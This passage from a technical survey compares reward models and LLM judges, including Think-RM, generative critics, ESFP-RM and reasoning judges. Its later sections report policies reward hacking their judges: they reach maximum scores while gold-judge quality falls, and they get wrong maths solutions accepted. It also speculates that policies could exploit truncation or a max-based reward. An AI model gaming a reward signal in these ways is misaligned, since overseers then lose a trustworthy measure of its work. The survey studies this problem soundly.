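The generative judge was less accurate on the training distribution but 5.9 points more accurate on RewardBench. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the RewardBench gap was 6.0 points. Much of the improvement that people credit to explanations may therefore come from the switch to generative scoring.

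The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of generative scoring, because the generative judge sees both responses together while the scalar model sees one at a time. Razin and colleagues tested generative models that score a single response by the probability of "Yes", and found that they behaved much like scalar models. Seeing both responses may therefore explain some of GRAM's advantage, though the two groups also tested different kinds of distribution shift.

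GRAM's extra pretraining uses response pairs without preference labels. The model reads a prompt and learns to write both responses, one after the other, which teaches it what responses to that kind of prompt look like. It then learns from labelled pairs to predict "A" or "B". In this second stage, the researchers use label smoothing, which sets the target at 90% for the preferred answer and 10% for the other. If d is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two letters and ε is the 10%, the loss becomes

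−log σ(d) + ε · d

GRAM's label-smoothed loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty that grows with d, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. With ε at 0.1, the loss is lowest at d = ln 9, or about 2.2, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as d grows. Smoothing alone raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench score by only 0.7 points, so most of GRAM's gain must depend on the unlabelled pretraining.

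This pretraining helps most when it covers the target domain. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries. Without the pretraining, accuracy was 56.5%. Pretraining on general responses with all summaries removed raised it to 67.4%, and pretraining on unlabelled summaries raised it to 74.7%. This is attractive for developers facing prompt shift because unlabelled responses in a new domain are easy to produce.

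The researchers also ran best-of-n selection with up to 244 responses and measured quality with a separate reward model. Quality under the baseline reward models declined beyond about 3 nats, or roughly 54 responses, and GRAM reduced this decline. A follow-up, *GRAM-R²* (2025), uses unlabelled data for self-training and teaches the model to write rationales as well as verdicts.

### One long explanation or many short ones

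Mahan and colleagues' judges wrote fairly short explanations. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to reason for a thousand tokens or more, so it could question its first impression and try another approach.

The researchers started with 10,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote ten long assessments of each pair. For each pair, the researchers kept the longest assessment that reached the right verdict. They dropped pairs with no correct assessment, which left about 6,000 examples. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these assessments, then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained a Bradley–Terry model and two judges with short explanations on the same pairs. One judge learned from explanations people had written, and the other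 from QwQ's brief summaries of its reasoning.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average number of tokens each judge wrote per comparison on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 75.6 | 78.1 | 68.3 | – |
| Short, from people | 81.0 | 80.8 | 67.8 | 102 |
| Short, from people, 16 votes | 80.1 | 81.8 | 68.1 | 1,535 |
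| Short, from QwQ | 76.1 | 78.3 | 67.5 | 401 |
| Short, from QwQ, 16 votes | 77.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 6,341 |
| Think-RM | 81.5 | 86.4 | 75.1 | 1,799 |

One long explanation was about 7 points more accurate on RM-Bench than sixteen short ones that used a similar number of tokens in total. One connected line of reasoning was evidently a better use of the computation than repeating a shallow one. RM-Bench puts style and correctness in conflict, and the short explanations did no better on it than the scalar model.

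Think-RM's gain was concentrated in RM-Bench's mathematics questions, where it scored 72.3%, compared with 59.5% for the Bradley–Terry model. This fits the argument that extra computation helps when checking an answer takes several steps. Checking a program also takes several steps, however, so it is harder to explain why Think-RM led by less than 1 point on code.

Think-RM also learned from the long reasoning of a stronger model, QwQ, so its lead does not come from length alone. QwQ also supplied one set of short explanations, which makes the comparison fairer, but a summary passes on less of its reasoning than a full transcript. The judge scored 75.2% on RM-Bench before the final GRPO stage, so that stage was not responsible for the result. The Bradley–Terry model learned from only about 6,000 pairs, far fewer than developers normally use.

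The gains from voting were much smaller than in *Generative Reward Models*. With 16 votes, no score in the table changed by more than 1.5 points, whereas 32 votes had added 3.4 points to STaR-DPO's RewardBench score. One possible reason is that Mahan and colleagues sampled at a high temperature, which makes individual verdicts more random and leaves more noise for voting to remove. Using voting as a training signal also takes a lot of compute. A GRPO group of eight responses has 28 possible pairs, and 32 explanations for each pair would make 896 explanations.

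### A critic that predicts success

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) reports some of the most striking figures for explanation under distribution shift, but for PPO critics rather than preference models. A critic reads a partly finished solution and predicts the expected return, here the probability that the current policy will reach the correct answer. Unlike a preference model, it does not compare responses or learn from human preferences. The right prediction also depends on the policy, since a stronger model might rescue a solution that a weaker one would not.

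The usual critic is discriminative. It outputs a number directly, as a scalar reward model does. The generative critic reasons about the problem's difficulty and the progress made, then gives an integer from 0 to 10, which the researchers divide by 10. They train it by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (outcome − prediction)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the final answer is correct and 0.36 if it is wrong.

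The researchers trained both critics on DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics problems. They then measured the critics' mean squared error on problems progressively less like those in DeepScaleR.

| Test problems | Generative critic's error | Discriminative critic's error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (no shift) | 0.053 | 0.067 | 20% |
| Math500 (mild shift) | 0.080 | 0.131 | 39% |
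| AIME24 (moderate shift) | 0.025 | 0.052 | 52% |
| GPQA, science questions (large shift) | 0.030 | 0.058 | 49% |

The generative critic's relative advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar sets than on the training distribution, though it did not keep growing at the largest shift. The percentages should be interpreted carefully because both critics made smaller errors on AIME24 than on their training distribution. The policy usually fails on AIME problems, so a critic can do well by predicting low values. The largest absolute reduction in error was on Math500.

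Shan and colleagues trained each type of critic ten times at several sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminative critics' errors varied sharply between random seeds and hardly improved with size, while the generative critics' errors varied much less and fell as the models grew. The researchers connect this to a theorem in complexity theory. It shows that a transformer answering in one pass can perform only a limited class of computations, and that writing intermediate steps extends that class. The theorem covers worst cases and allows far longer reasoning than is practical for a critic, so it makes their explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

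Writing an explanation was not enough by itself. Prompted GPT-5 had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 can solve the problems but lacks information about how often this particular policy solves them.

The generative critic also improved policy training modestly. Policies averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks with the generative critic, 50.4% with the discriminative one and 50.2% with GRPO, which uses no critic. Each iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. In all these runs, programs checked the final answers, so the reward was reliable. A critic's prediction is a baseline for that reward, and errors in a baseline mostly add noise, whereas errors in a reward model change what the policy is trained to do. These results therefore do not show that a generative model would be a safe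 source of reward.

### How fine-tuned judges age

Even if explanations help with unfamiliar prompts, a judge also has to cope with models that improve after its training. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two groups of language models. Models in the weaker group solved 17% to 26% of the DeepScaleR problems at the first attempt, while those in the stronger group, which were mostly newer, solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model, so the judge could not succeed by recognising which model was better.

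The researchers trained three judges, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, on a teacher model's explanations and verdicts, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both. They measured accuracy with a metric that accounts for sensitivity to the order of the two responses.

All nine judges trained on the weaker models' solutions were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. In the reverse test, eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger models' solutions did worse on the weaker models' solutions, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Since accuracy dropped in both directions, the cause was apparently the mismatch with the training data, rather than stronger models' mistakes being harder to spot.

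Retraining the judges from scratch on the stronger models' solutions raised their accuracy on those solutions in every case, by 4.3 to 7.0 points with DPO and by 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning. The retrained judges remained usable on the weaker models' solutions, with accuracy between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the original judges'.

Continuing to train the existing judge on the new solutions takes fewer resources. Singh and colleagues tested this with DPO. The table combines the differences they report to show accuracy on the stronger models' solutions, in points above or below the original judge's accuracy on the weaker models' solutions.

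| Judge | Original | Trained further | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | −5.5 | −2.2 | +1.5 |
| Ministral, 8B | −1.6 | −1.5 | +2.7 |
| Mistral, 24B | −3.2 | −2.5 | +1.2 |

On these figures, further training recovered a little under half of the available gain for the Llama judge and very little for the other two. Singh and colleagues conclude more optimistically that the advantage of retraining from scratch largely disappears for the Ministral and Mistral judges. That is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which the further-trained Mistral judge scored 1.7 points below the original on the weaker models' solutions and a further 0.8 points lower on the stronger models' solutions, for a total of −2.5, compared with +1.2 for the retrained judge.

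The judges were usually less accurate at grading new solutions when they had not seen the question in training, even if it came from the same dataset. Accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 cases, by as much as 10.2 points, and the largest judge usually lost the most. The judges may have partly memorised the answers to their training questions, which would let them check a new solution without following its reasoning.

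These judges were trained to explain their verdicts, but they still became less reliable over time. The study included no scalar reward models, so it does not show whether judges that explain their verdicts degrade more slowly than scalar models do.

### When explaining judges train policies

Most of this evidence comes from fixed responses. Using responses from stronger models, as Singh and colleagues do, is a better test than randomly editing old text, but those models were not trained to maximise the judge's scores, so this does not test policy shift.

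In a small test of policy training, Hong and colleagues had their judges compare the policy's sampled responses to each prompt with one another, and calculated advantages directly from those comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, the policies trained with Think-RM's two versions had length-corrected win rates of 31.6% and 31.9%, while those trained with the short-explanation judges had 31.7% and 31.9%. Longer reasoning brought no clear benefit after length correction. One Think-RM policy had a much higher uncorrected win rate, 47.2%, but its responses were also the longest. The Bradley–Terry policy had a length-corrected win rate of only 27.5%, but it was trained with a different procedure, so the reward model may not explain the gap.

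*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports a larger experiment, which trained judges to compare short stories using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs more often than judges that gave only a verdict. The ranking reversed when the researchers used the judges to train policies with online DPO, in which the judge repeatedly compares new pairs of stories from the current policy. In seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average difference in peak rating was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of direct comparisons.

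More accurate reasoning judges did not always train better policies. One judge trained a better policy partway through its own training, when it was 79.2% accurate, than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

The reversal may not be due to the reasoning. The verdict-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so the training methods also differed. The gold judge also gave verdicts without reasoning and came from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. In one setting, when the policy trained by the verdict-only judge was at its peak rating, 94% of the stories sampled from it began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

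## ESFP-RM: a small masked model that scores with generated explanations

ESFP-RM (Explanation based Slot Framework for Prediction), introduced in August 2025, uses one language model to write explanations and a much smaller one to read them and score the response. The judges described so far did both steps themselves. ESFP-RM's developers claim it gives more stable and more general reward signals than generative reward models.

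### Filling in a blank

The generative judges in the previous section are all autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the tokens before it. A masked language model instead learns to fill in words hidden from a text, using the words on both sides. To predict the missing word in "The ___ barked at the postman", an autoregressive model can use only "The", while a masked model can also use "barked". Masked models are good at reading tasks such as classification but poorly suited to writing long texts. ESFP-RM uses the large versions of two masked models, BERT and DeBERTa. Each has a few hundred million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for the autoregressive models in the same experiments.

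Masked models can work as reward models without explanations. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) tried several ways of adapting ModernBERT, a newer masked model. A fill-in-the-blank prompt worked better than an added classification layer. The prompt contains the question and both responses, and the model completes a sentence naming the better one. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

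| Reward model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 400M, one model per category | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| ModernBERT, 150M, one model per category | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| ModernBERT, 400M, one model for all categories | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama3-SteerLM, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

The 400-million-parameter specialists came close to a model 175 times their size on reasoning and safety. Pan warns that the results are not directly comparable, because the small models received both responses together, which the official RewardBench test does not allow. The reasoning score also includes the mathematics pairs in which the answer format reveals the correct solution.

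These small models had more trouble when one model had to handle every category. The single model trained on all categories did worse overall than specialists with well under half as many parameters, and averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a good all-round model either. Chat was the specialists' weakest category, which Pan suspects is because they lacked the conversational training that larger language models usually receive. An extra round of training on conversations raised the chat score to 83.9%. ESFP-RM also has to judge conversations, and its developers' main claim is that it can do so without training on preferences.

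### Two explanations and one score

To score a response, ESFP-RM first uses an OPT model, one of Meta's autoregressive models, to generate two opposing explanations of 50 to 80 words each, regardless of whether the response is correct. The first prompt states that the response is correct and asks why it is helpful, honest and harmless, while the second states that it is incorrect and asks why it is unhelpful, deceptive and harmful.

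The masked model then reads the user's prompt, the response, a question asking whether the answer is correct, a blank for "Yes" or "No", and one of the explanations, which begins with "because". It fills the blank once with each explanation, and the reward is the higher of the two probabilities of "Yes":

reward = max{P(Yes | prompt, response, case for), P(Yes | prompt, response, case against)}

The blank comes before the explanation, so only a model that reads in both directions can use the explanation to fill it. For autoregressive judges, the order of critique and verdict is a design choice that has its own effects. Every response gets one explanation arguing for it and one arguing against it, so the explanations do not show which responses are good.

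The choice of the maximum matters. Suppose the masked model gives two responses these probabilities of "Yes".

| Response | With the case for | With the case against | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.415 |

The responses are almost tied when scored by the maximum. When scored by the average, A leads by 0.135, because it kept some probability after the model read an argument against it, whereas B's probability fell sharply. The two rules can also rank the responses differently. If B's second probability were 0.60, its average would rise to 0.69, above A's, but A would still have the higher maximum.

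If the favourable explanation nearly always produces the higher probability, the case against a response will rarely affect its reward. A policy could then earn a high reward by writing responses that are easy to defend, even if they are also easy to criticise. Averaging the two probabilities would partly correct this.

The cautious rules for ensembles use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Taking the highest score instead gives uncertain responses a bonus. Suppose both probabilities average 0.50 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 because the wording of OPT's explanations varies between samples. If the variation is roughly normal, the higher of the two averages about 0.56. This bonus of about 0.06 is three times the gap between A and B in the table. The masked model returns the same probability for the same text, so any such variation would come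 from the explanations.

The masked model does not simply repeat the explanation's assessment. In one of the developers' examples, a newcomer asks how to find a trustworthy partner in the BDSM community, and the response gives advice about consent, boundaries and safety. One explanation praises the response warmly, but the response's reward is only 0.32, so the probability of "Yes" given that explanation was at most 0.32. A discriminative reward model gave the same response 0.67. In another example, the response refuses a request for sexual content involving a minor, and ESFP-RM scores it at 0.84, compared with 0.43 from the discriminative model. The higher score for the refusal is clearly an improvement, but the lower score for the BDSM advice is debatable, because the advice is cautious and answers the question.

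### Results from policy training

The developers used ESFP-RM to train policies, which few studies of judges that generate explanations have done. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned it on good answers and then trained it with PPO. One task was general conversation, using HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. The other was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

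GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting policy and those of a stronger opponent, a policy trained by PPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Against the stronger opponent, the policies trained with ESFP-RM won 61.11% of decided comparisons for helpfulness, 61.22% for harmlessness and 70.41% for summaries. These figures are for the version whose masked model had no training on preferences. The developers also fine-tuned a version for 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, but report fairly small gains on these three tasks.

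These win rates leave out ties. With 36 wins, 41 ties and 23 losses, for instance, the win rate is 36/59, or 61%, although the policy won only 36% of all comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win would give 56.5%. Leaving out ties is legitimate, but it makes a small advantage look larger when ties are common. A policy with 6 wins, 90 ties and 4 losses would have a win rate of 60%.

ESFP-RM did not win every comparison. For summaries against the stronger opponent, a plain generative reward model without explanations reached 73.08%, ahead of ESFP-RM's 70.41%. This exception weakens the developers' case, because the plain model has neither of the features that are supposed to make ESFP-RM better. The harmlessness results against the weaker opponent support their case. A generative reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B reached 68.67% without explanations and 74.63% with them, and ESFP-RM with BERT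 reached 79.66%.

Sampling error could account for some of these differences. Suppose a round has 100 comparisons, of which 59 are decided and 61% of those are wins. The standard error is then

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 59) = 0.064

or 6.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 49% to 73%. Eight such rounds with different prompts would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points and narrow the interval to about 57% to 65%. If the rounds reused the same prompts, they would add much less information, and the true uncertainty would be closer to that of a single round.

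On the same assumptions, eight rounds would be too few to show which reward model is better for summaries. Even if all 800 comparisons for each model had a winner, the plain generative model's 2.7-point lead over ESFP-RM would be only about 1.2 standard errors. The plain generative model may therefore be no better than ESFP-RM on summaries, but the result does not support the claim that ESFP-RM is superior. The 5-point lead on harmlessness would be about 1.8 standard errors if 59% of the comparisons had a winner, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

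Sampling error also leaves out the variation between training runs. A policy trained with the same reward model but a different random seed might have won noticeably more or less often. The paper reports no spread across seeds, test of repeated scoring, or curve of proxy and gold reward during training, either in its main results or in its appendices. The claim that the signal is "stable" therefore rests on win rates, which measure how good the final policies were, but not whether the reward was steady during training or whether quality had already peaked and begun to fall.

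The missing training curves are more regrettable because the developers used loose PPO clipping. They report a clip value of 0.8, which lets the ratio between new and old probabilities range from 0.2 to 1.8 before clipping takes effect. A common value is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. If training stayed smooth with such loose clipping, a plot of the gold reward would be good evidence for the developers' claim.

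### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

The evidence for generality comes from two preference datasets. RMB covers 49 kinds of real-world request, divided into helpfulness and harmlessness. SHP contains 385,000 collective human preferences between answers to questions in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For designs tested with two underlying models, it shows only the one with the higher average, except for the masked models, where it shows both versions.

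| Reward model | RMB, helpful | RMB, harmless | SHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.37 | 67.03 | 53.56 | 58.65 |
| Pairwise preference model, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.84 | 65.78 | 53.56 | 58.06 |
| Generative, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.08 | 64.38 | 51.92 | 56.46 |
| Generative with explanations, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.19 | 68.25 | 51.47 | 57.97 |
| Masked without explanations, BERT | 45.79 | 55.09 | 50.77 | 50.55 |
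| Masked without explanations, DeBERTa | 52.56 | 60.12 | 50.87 | 54.52 |
| ESFP-RM, BERT | 59.07 | 68.11 | 53.86 | 60.35 |
| ESFP-RM, DeBERTa | 61.42 | 69.12 | 52.77 | 61.10 |

ESFP-RM with DeBERTa has the best average, 2.45 points above the best Bradley–Terry model and 3.13 above the best generative model with explanations. Most of this lead comes from the helpfulness half of RMB, where ESFP-RM beats those two models by 6.05 and 7.23 points. On harmlessness, its lead over the generative model with explanations is under 1 point. On SHP, it scores 52.77%, close to the 50% expected from guessing and below the best Bradley–Terry and pairwise models. ESFP-RM with BERT has the highest SHP score, but only by 0.3 points. None of these models predicts SHP preferences well, so SHP scores are weak evidence of which design generalises best.

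Explanations helped the masked models far more than the autoregressive ones. They raised average accuracy by 9.8 points with BERT and 6.6 with DeBERTa, but by only 1.5 with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen. The developers conclude that masked models make better use of explanations, which fits these figures. But without explanations, both masked models were much less accurate on average than the autoregressive judges, so being a masked model is no advantage in itself. OPT also contributes knowledge that BERT and DeBERTa may lack, which gives them more room to improve than a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

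Training may also explain part of this. Pan's masked models were trained for the task and reached high accuracy on RewardBench without explanations. RewardBench is a different test and easier in some respects, so the scores are not comparable, but the result suggests that a trained masked model would have been a stronger baseline than the near-chance ones in the table. That comparison would also show whether explanations still help once a masked model has learned from preferences.

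The developers also may not have trained the competing reward models as carefully as ESFP-RM. Their appendix lists fine-tuning settings for ESFP-RM but not for the Bradley–Terry, pairwise or generative models. The same doubt applies to the policy results, because a poorly trained Bradley–Terry model would produce a weak policy and raise every win rate against it. A fair comparison would train each design on the same preference pairs and tune its settings with similar effort.

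RMB and SHP are out-of-distribution for a Bradley–Terry model because they differ from the preference data it was trained on. An ESFP-RM that was not trained on preferences has no such data, so these tests simply measure its accuracy. Comparing how well the two signals generalise would also require both models' accuracy on pairs like those the Bradley–Terry model was trained on, to show how far each model's accuracy falls on the new data. Both test sets contain fixed responses, so they measure prompt shift but not policy shift.

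### Long responses and the cost of explanations

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and developers usually run DeBERTa at the same length. An explanation of 50 to 80 words takes up roughly 70 to 110 tokens, which leaves about 400 for the user's prompt, the response and the question. Many ordinary answers are longer than that, including many of the detailed ones in RM-Bench.

An input that is too long for the masked model has to be truncated. Cutting off the end removes the explanation, which comes last. If the end of the response is cut instead, a policy could add padding or mistakes there without changing the response text that the masked model receives. OPT's case against the response might mention them, but the maximum could discard that case. A masked model that accepts longer inputs would avoid the problem. ModernBERT, which Pan used, accepts about 8,000 tokens.

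ESFP-RM also takes more computation than the small size of its scorer suggests. Every response needs two explanations from OPT and two passes through the masked model, and writing the explanations takes most of the computation if OPT has billions of parameters. In the developers' PPO runs, each prompt had 16 sampled responses, which required 32 explanations. A pairwise judge would still need much more computation to compare all 120 pairs of those responses.

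### How good the explanations need to be

OPT comes in many sizes, so the developers could vary the quality of the explanations while keeping the masked model the same. They used seven versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the explanations. As the explanations got better, both the win rate against the PPO opponent and the accuracy on unfamiliar data improved markedly at first but soon levelled off.

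The developers take this as a sign of robustness, since the method does not require highly accurate explanations. In practice, a moderately sized OPT model may be enough. But it is unclear what the masked model takes from the text. If an explanation helped by pointing out specific errors, more accurate explanations should keep helping for some time, unless the masked model is too small to use them. A model that mainly responds to general wording, such as whether the praise fits the response at all, would gain little from further accuracy.

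Swapping the explanations would separate these possibilities. Developers could give the masked model a favourable and an unfavourable explanation written for a different response, or two fixed sentences, one calling the answer helpful and the other calling it unhelpful. If accuracy stayed about the same, the gain in accuracy could not come from the content of the explanations. If accuracy fell back towards the level without explanations, that would be much stronger evidence that the masked model uses the reasons they give.

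### Does better comprehension make a better reward model?

The design is based on the argument that a reward model is limited by how well it understands language. The developers compare reward modelling to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one of their examples, the premise describes a woman with a very big grin, and the hypothesis that she is very happy counts as entailed.

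Natural language inference and reward modelling both take a pair of texts and return a score, which depends on logical consistency for inference and on human preference for reward modelling. The developers therefore treat reward modelling as a special case of inference, and conclude that improving a model's comprehension should directly improve its rewards. The shared format does not establish this. Plagiarism detection also scores a pair of texts, and a model that is good at inference need not be good at detecting plagiarism. Comprehension surely helps a model judge responses, but people also choose between answers on tone, length and taste, which inference does not test.

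To support the link, the developers ran a regression on 800 natural language inference examples and report a strong correlation between ability at inference and at reward modelling. They measured the model's confidence on each example twice, first with the labels "entailment" and "contradiction", then by asking whether the answer was correct, with "Yes" standing for entailment and "No" for contradiction. The premise and hypothesis were the same both times. A correlation between the two measures shows that the model responds similarly to two versions of the same question, but not that models with better comprehension predict human preferences better, because neither measure includes human preferences between responses.

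A suitable test would measure many models on both inference and real preference pairs. But larger and newer models would probably do better on both, so the comparison would have to control for size and training data before attributing better preference judgements to comprehension.

A separate concern is that the explanations in the inference test often give away the label. The examples came from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a dataset whose annotators were given the correct label and asked to explain it. For instance, one annotator explained a contradiction by writing that holding a stick implies using hands, "so it is not empty-handed". When Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, it was right 96.83% of the time.

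The ESFP-RM paper justifies its design partly by reporting that masked models given explanations did much better on inference than mainstream autoregressive models. If those explanations were written for the correct label, however, a model could score well by reading the label off the explanation, and the result might only mean that masked models are better at spotting the label in the text. This leak would not affect ESFP-RM itself, which always receives an explanation for each verdict, but the result would also not be evidence that ESFP-RM comprehends text better.

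Results from the same dataset give some support to the idea that explanations demand more of a model than labels do. Camburu and colleagues trained two networks that saw only the hypothesis and so had to rely on superficial cues. One predicted the correct label for 66 of 100 examples, while the other wrote a correct explanation for only about 7.

Requiring explanations did not improve accuracy, however. A network that predicted the label and also wrote an explanation was right 83.96% of the time, compared with 84.01% without explanations. When one network wrote an explanation and a second chose the label from that explanation alone, accuracy fell to 81.71% at best. ESFP-RM also separates explaining from scoring, but its scorer reads the prompt and the response as well as the explanation, so it may be able to reject a bad explanation.

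## Reasoning and non-reasoning judges compared in policy training

ESFP-RM's developers compared finished policies but published no gold-reward curve. In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale University published such curves for policies trained with reasoning and non-reasoning judges. A reasoning judge writes out its thinking before giving a score, while a non-reasoning judge gives only the score. Reasoning judges had already done better on fixed test sets, and the researchers tested whether they also train better policies.

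### How the experiment worked

The experiment used the gold-reward method, with a language-model judge in place of the scalar gold model. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, which scored responses from 0 to 9. Smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to reproduce its scores from about 164,000 examples. The non-reasoning judges learned from the scores alone. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), and were then trained with GRPO, using rewards for matching its scores.

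To measure how closely each judge matched the gold judge, the team used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement compares the two judges' scores for the same response. Chance disagreement compares pairs of scores drawn at random from all responses. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the squared difference between two scores averages 1 for the same response and 8 for random pairs, alpha is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, or 87.5 on the team's 0-to-100 scale.

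Whole-number scores would produce many ties within a GRPO group. The reward in policy training was therefore the judge's expected score, which uses the probability the judge gives to each possible score:

reward = 0 · P(0) + 1 · P(1) + … + 9 · P(9)

If a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, the reward is the weighted average, 7.4. A response with chances of 80% and 20% gets 7.2. Using the most likely score instead would give both responses a 7, leaving GRPO no difference in reward between them to learn from.

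The three starting policies were instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, one each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The team trained them for up to 1,200 steps, during which the training judge and the gold judge both scored the policies' responses to a separate set of test prompts.

### Judges that give only a score

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually received the highest possible reward, 9, from the judge used in training, while the gold judge's scores fell sharply. With larger training judges, the gold judge's scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

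A KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking either. The team tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with the largest judge and the Llama policy, and the hacking looked much the same at all of them. Gao and colleagues had found the same for scalar reward models, so switching to a generative judge does not by itself make the penalty more effective.

These results depend on a gold judge that is itself a language model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) avoids this by using mathematics problems with known answers to test how judge size affects reward hacking. It trained small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on school word problems from GSM8K. An off-the-shelf judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was right.

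The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy that solved 33% of held-out problems before this training. Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted, steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
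| 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The largest judge was the hardest to exploit, but it still accepted nearly three times as many wrong solutions as at the start of training, and the policy solved no more problems than before. In one wrong solution it accepted, written by a larger policy, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

Using exact answers as the reward did not clearly improve this small policy either, so the judge may not be the reason its accuracy stayed flat. The same reward raised the accuracy of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters by 5.4 points, and no judge clearly matched that gain. The judges' errors therefore seem to have kept the larger policy from improving as much as it could have.

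Developers can't infer a judge's resistance from its parameter count alone. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge came to accept 76% of wrong solutions and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge 89%, compared with 47% for the Qwen judge of similar size. Wang's runs lasted at most 250 steps, too short to show whether the best judge would have stayed resistant in runs as long as Meta's and Yale's.

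### Judges that reason first

Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters again earned nearly the highest reward from those judges, but this time the gold judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold scores still fell after peaking, but they peaked higher and fell less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

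The team then varied how it trained the judges and what information it gave them. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold judge on fixed data and the gold scores of the policies trained with it.

| Judge | Agreement (α × 100) | Result under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
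| Reasoning, 4B | 85.94 | Scores kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.34 | Scores kept rising |
| Reasoning, 4B, no distillation | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, no distillation | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.88 | Reward hacking, more severe than at medium effort |

Agreement predicted the outcome of policy training poorly. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, while the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge succeeded with agreement almost 4 points lower. Three judges with agreement between 85.94 and 85.99 each had a different outcome.

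This is partly because alpha, like pairwise accuracy, barely changes when a judge makes a serious error on a rare kind of response, and partly because alpha depends on how varied the responses are. In the earlier example, the average squared difference between random pairs of scores was 8. If a trained policy's responses were so similar that this fell to 2, the same average squared error of 1 would reduce alpha from 0.875 to 0.5. A judge can therefore agree closely with the gold judge on a mixture of good and bad responses but be much less useful for ranking the similar responses in a GRPO group.

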